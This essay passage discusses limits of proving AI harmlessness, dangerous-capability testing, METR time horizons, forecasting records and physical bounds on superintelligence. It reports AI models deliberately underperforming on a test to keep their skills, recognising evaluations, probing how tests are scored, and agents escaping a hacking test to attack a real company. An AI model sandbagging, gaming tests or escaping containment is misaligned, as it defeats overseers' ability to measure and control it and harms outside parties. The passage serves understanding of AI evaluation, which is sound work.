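This proof doesn't depend on a program's intelligence, because it works just as well for short and simple programs. It also applies only to a checker that has to be right about *every* program, so people can still prove things about a particular one. For example, a program that adds two numbers and then stops is plainly harmless. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, does exactly what its specification requires. A cautious developer could also refuse to run any program without such a proof, but this would mean rejecting some harmless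 programs.

Proofs about AI systems also face practical obstacles. Nobody has a precise mathematical definition of harm, and a large language model consists of hundreds of billions of numbers that were adjusted in training, not written to a specification. These obstacles are serious, but they come from how developers build AI now, and a different design might avoid some of them.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives a separate proof that people can't predict everything a superintelligence will do, even if they know its goals. If a person could predict all its decisions, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. This is a general form of the argument about Deep Blue.

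We can't completely predict what a superintelligence would do, but partial predictions may be enough. A beginner at chess can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen. An engineer can predict that a computer with no network connection won't send an email, whatever software it runs. The engineer would be wrong only if the software could signal through some physical effect the engineer hadn't thought of, but a superintelligence might find one.

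### Showing that a model is too weak

AI companies can't prove that their models are harmless, so they test them. Several have published *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they say they will add safeguards. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems.

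Because testers can't let a model attack a real power station, they give it easier tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software or breaking into a simulated network. They also try to bring out its full ability by giving it tools, stopping it from refusing dangerous requests and allowing many attempts. If it still fails, they argue that it couldn't do the harder and more dangerous task either.

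Failure on the easier tasks matters because repeated failure on the dangerous task would be weak evidence that a model can't do it. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, if 100 copies each tried once, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%.

Test results also go out of date. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute grows that much in about seven months at the tenfold yearly rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

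Concluding from a failed test that a model lacks an ability also assumes that the model was trying. In 2024, Apollo Research let Claude 3.5 Sonnet find a document which said that developers would remove its arithmetic skills if it scored above 50% on a test, and its score fell sharply. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

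By 2026 models were acting on the knowledge that they were being tested. The agents that broke into Hugging Face spent days trying to learn how their test was scored. They were trying to pass, so their results didn't understate their ability. A system trying to seem weak could use the same knowledge to fail the tests that mattered.

### Running out of hard tasks

Even an honest effort tells testers little if the tasks are too easy. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. METR gives each model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results:

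success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
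| Claude Mythos Preview | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first two values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). A correction in March lowered METR's values for recent models by up to 20%. METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Estimating *h* requires tasks that the model often fails, and METR has too few that are long enough. The last figure is therefore only a lower bound. It doesn't mean that the model could replace a person for 16 hours of any kind of work, because the tasks are tidier than most jobs and most jobs require a success rate above 50%.

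The UK AI Security Institute had the same trouble with its hacking tasks. Mythos Preview solved all of the longest ones, and progress was faster than both trends the institute had estimated.

OpenAI first treated a model as "High" for hacking, one level below Critical, in February 2026. On 7 August, according to Reuters, it said it "cannot rule out" that an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. Between those two dates, OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was below the Critical level but hadn't yet concluded that it had reached it, so the tests gave no useful upper limit on what the model could do.

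### How good have forecasts been?

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI performance on MATH, a set of difficult school competition problems. Forecasters expected the best model to solve about 13% of them by June 2022, but it solved 50%. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts on AI and other risks gave 8.6%. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal results in July 2025. The institute said in 2026 that recent test results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

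Other forecasts have held up well. OpenAI predicted how accurately GPT-4 would predict text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power. Genewein and colleagues describe the *scaling laws* behind such forecasts as highly predictive over a limited range. METR's more recent trend has also held up so far. In January 2026, METR estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. Starting from GPT-5, the slower trend implies a horizon of about 7 hours by March 2026, and the faster one about 19. Mythos Preview's horizon of at least 16 hours clearly fits the faster trend better.

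People have more often been too optimistic about what AI would do outside tests. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years. Nearly ten years later, American hospitals were short of radiologists.

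A randomised trial that METR published in 2025 found the same kind of error on a smaller scale. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. They expected AI tools to make them 24% faster, but took 19% longer when they were allowed to use them. Afterwards, they still believed the tools had sped them up. The trial used early-2025 tools, so it is a poor guide to what later ones can do, but it shows that even the people doing the work can misjudge AI's effect on it.

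Power depends on effects in the world, and forecasts of those effects have been less accurate. A forecaster would have to predict how much computing power developers will have, how capable it will make their systems, and how much those systems could achieve against opposition. Genewein and colleagues consider computing power the most predictable of the three. They say that if it keeps growing exponentially, abilities could grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between. There is no established trend to extrapolate for what systems could achieve against opposition.

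### Lower and upper bounds

Even without a forecast, we can identify some things a superintelligence could do and some it couldn't. The safest lower bound is what people have already done, because a superintelligence can by definition do any cognitive task at least as well as a person with the same information and tools.

This bound is higher than it sounds. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* gives the example of Trevor Rainbolt, who identifies places from photographs and once correctly guessed that a picture of nothing but blue sky came from Indonesia. Most people would have called that impossible. People have also founded companies, talked strangers out of their savings and taken over countries. But they had human bodies, legal rights and often friends who trusted them, so their successes set a firm lower bound only for a system with equivalent advantages.

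The upper bounds come from physics, and some are very exact. AI Impacts calculates that each time a pinball hits one of the round disks on the table, uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of 5^12, or roughly 240 million, so an error the width of an atom becomes one of about two centimetres. No amount of intelligence could predict the ball's path beyond that point.

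Most of the abilities that matter for power lie between these bounds. For example, nobody has built a molecular assembler or disabled all of a nuclear state's missiles in one attack, but no known law of physics forbids either.

Experiments could raise the lower bound. Researchers could give AI systems of different abilities the same small budget and restricted access, then measure how much each gained against human opponents, as Kaufman does with missing chess pieces. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested training a system only on what people knew in about 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. If it did, that would be evidence that a superintelligence could get further than people from the same observations, and so might need fewer experiments.

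Better defences could lower the upper bound on a superintelligence's power, at least for particular routes of attack. If developers proved that the software running a power grid had no exploitable flaws, as the Australian researchers did for some kinds of flaw in seL4, even a superintelligence would have to attack the grid another way, perhaps through its staff or hardware.

Experiments on gaining power are most informative when they are realistic, but realism also makes them dangerous. OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 revealed more than any simulation had about how AI agents would fare against a working company, but only because the agents escaped the test and attacked a real company.
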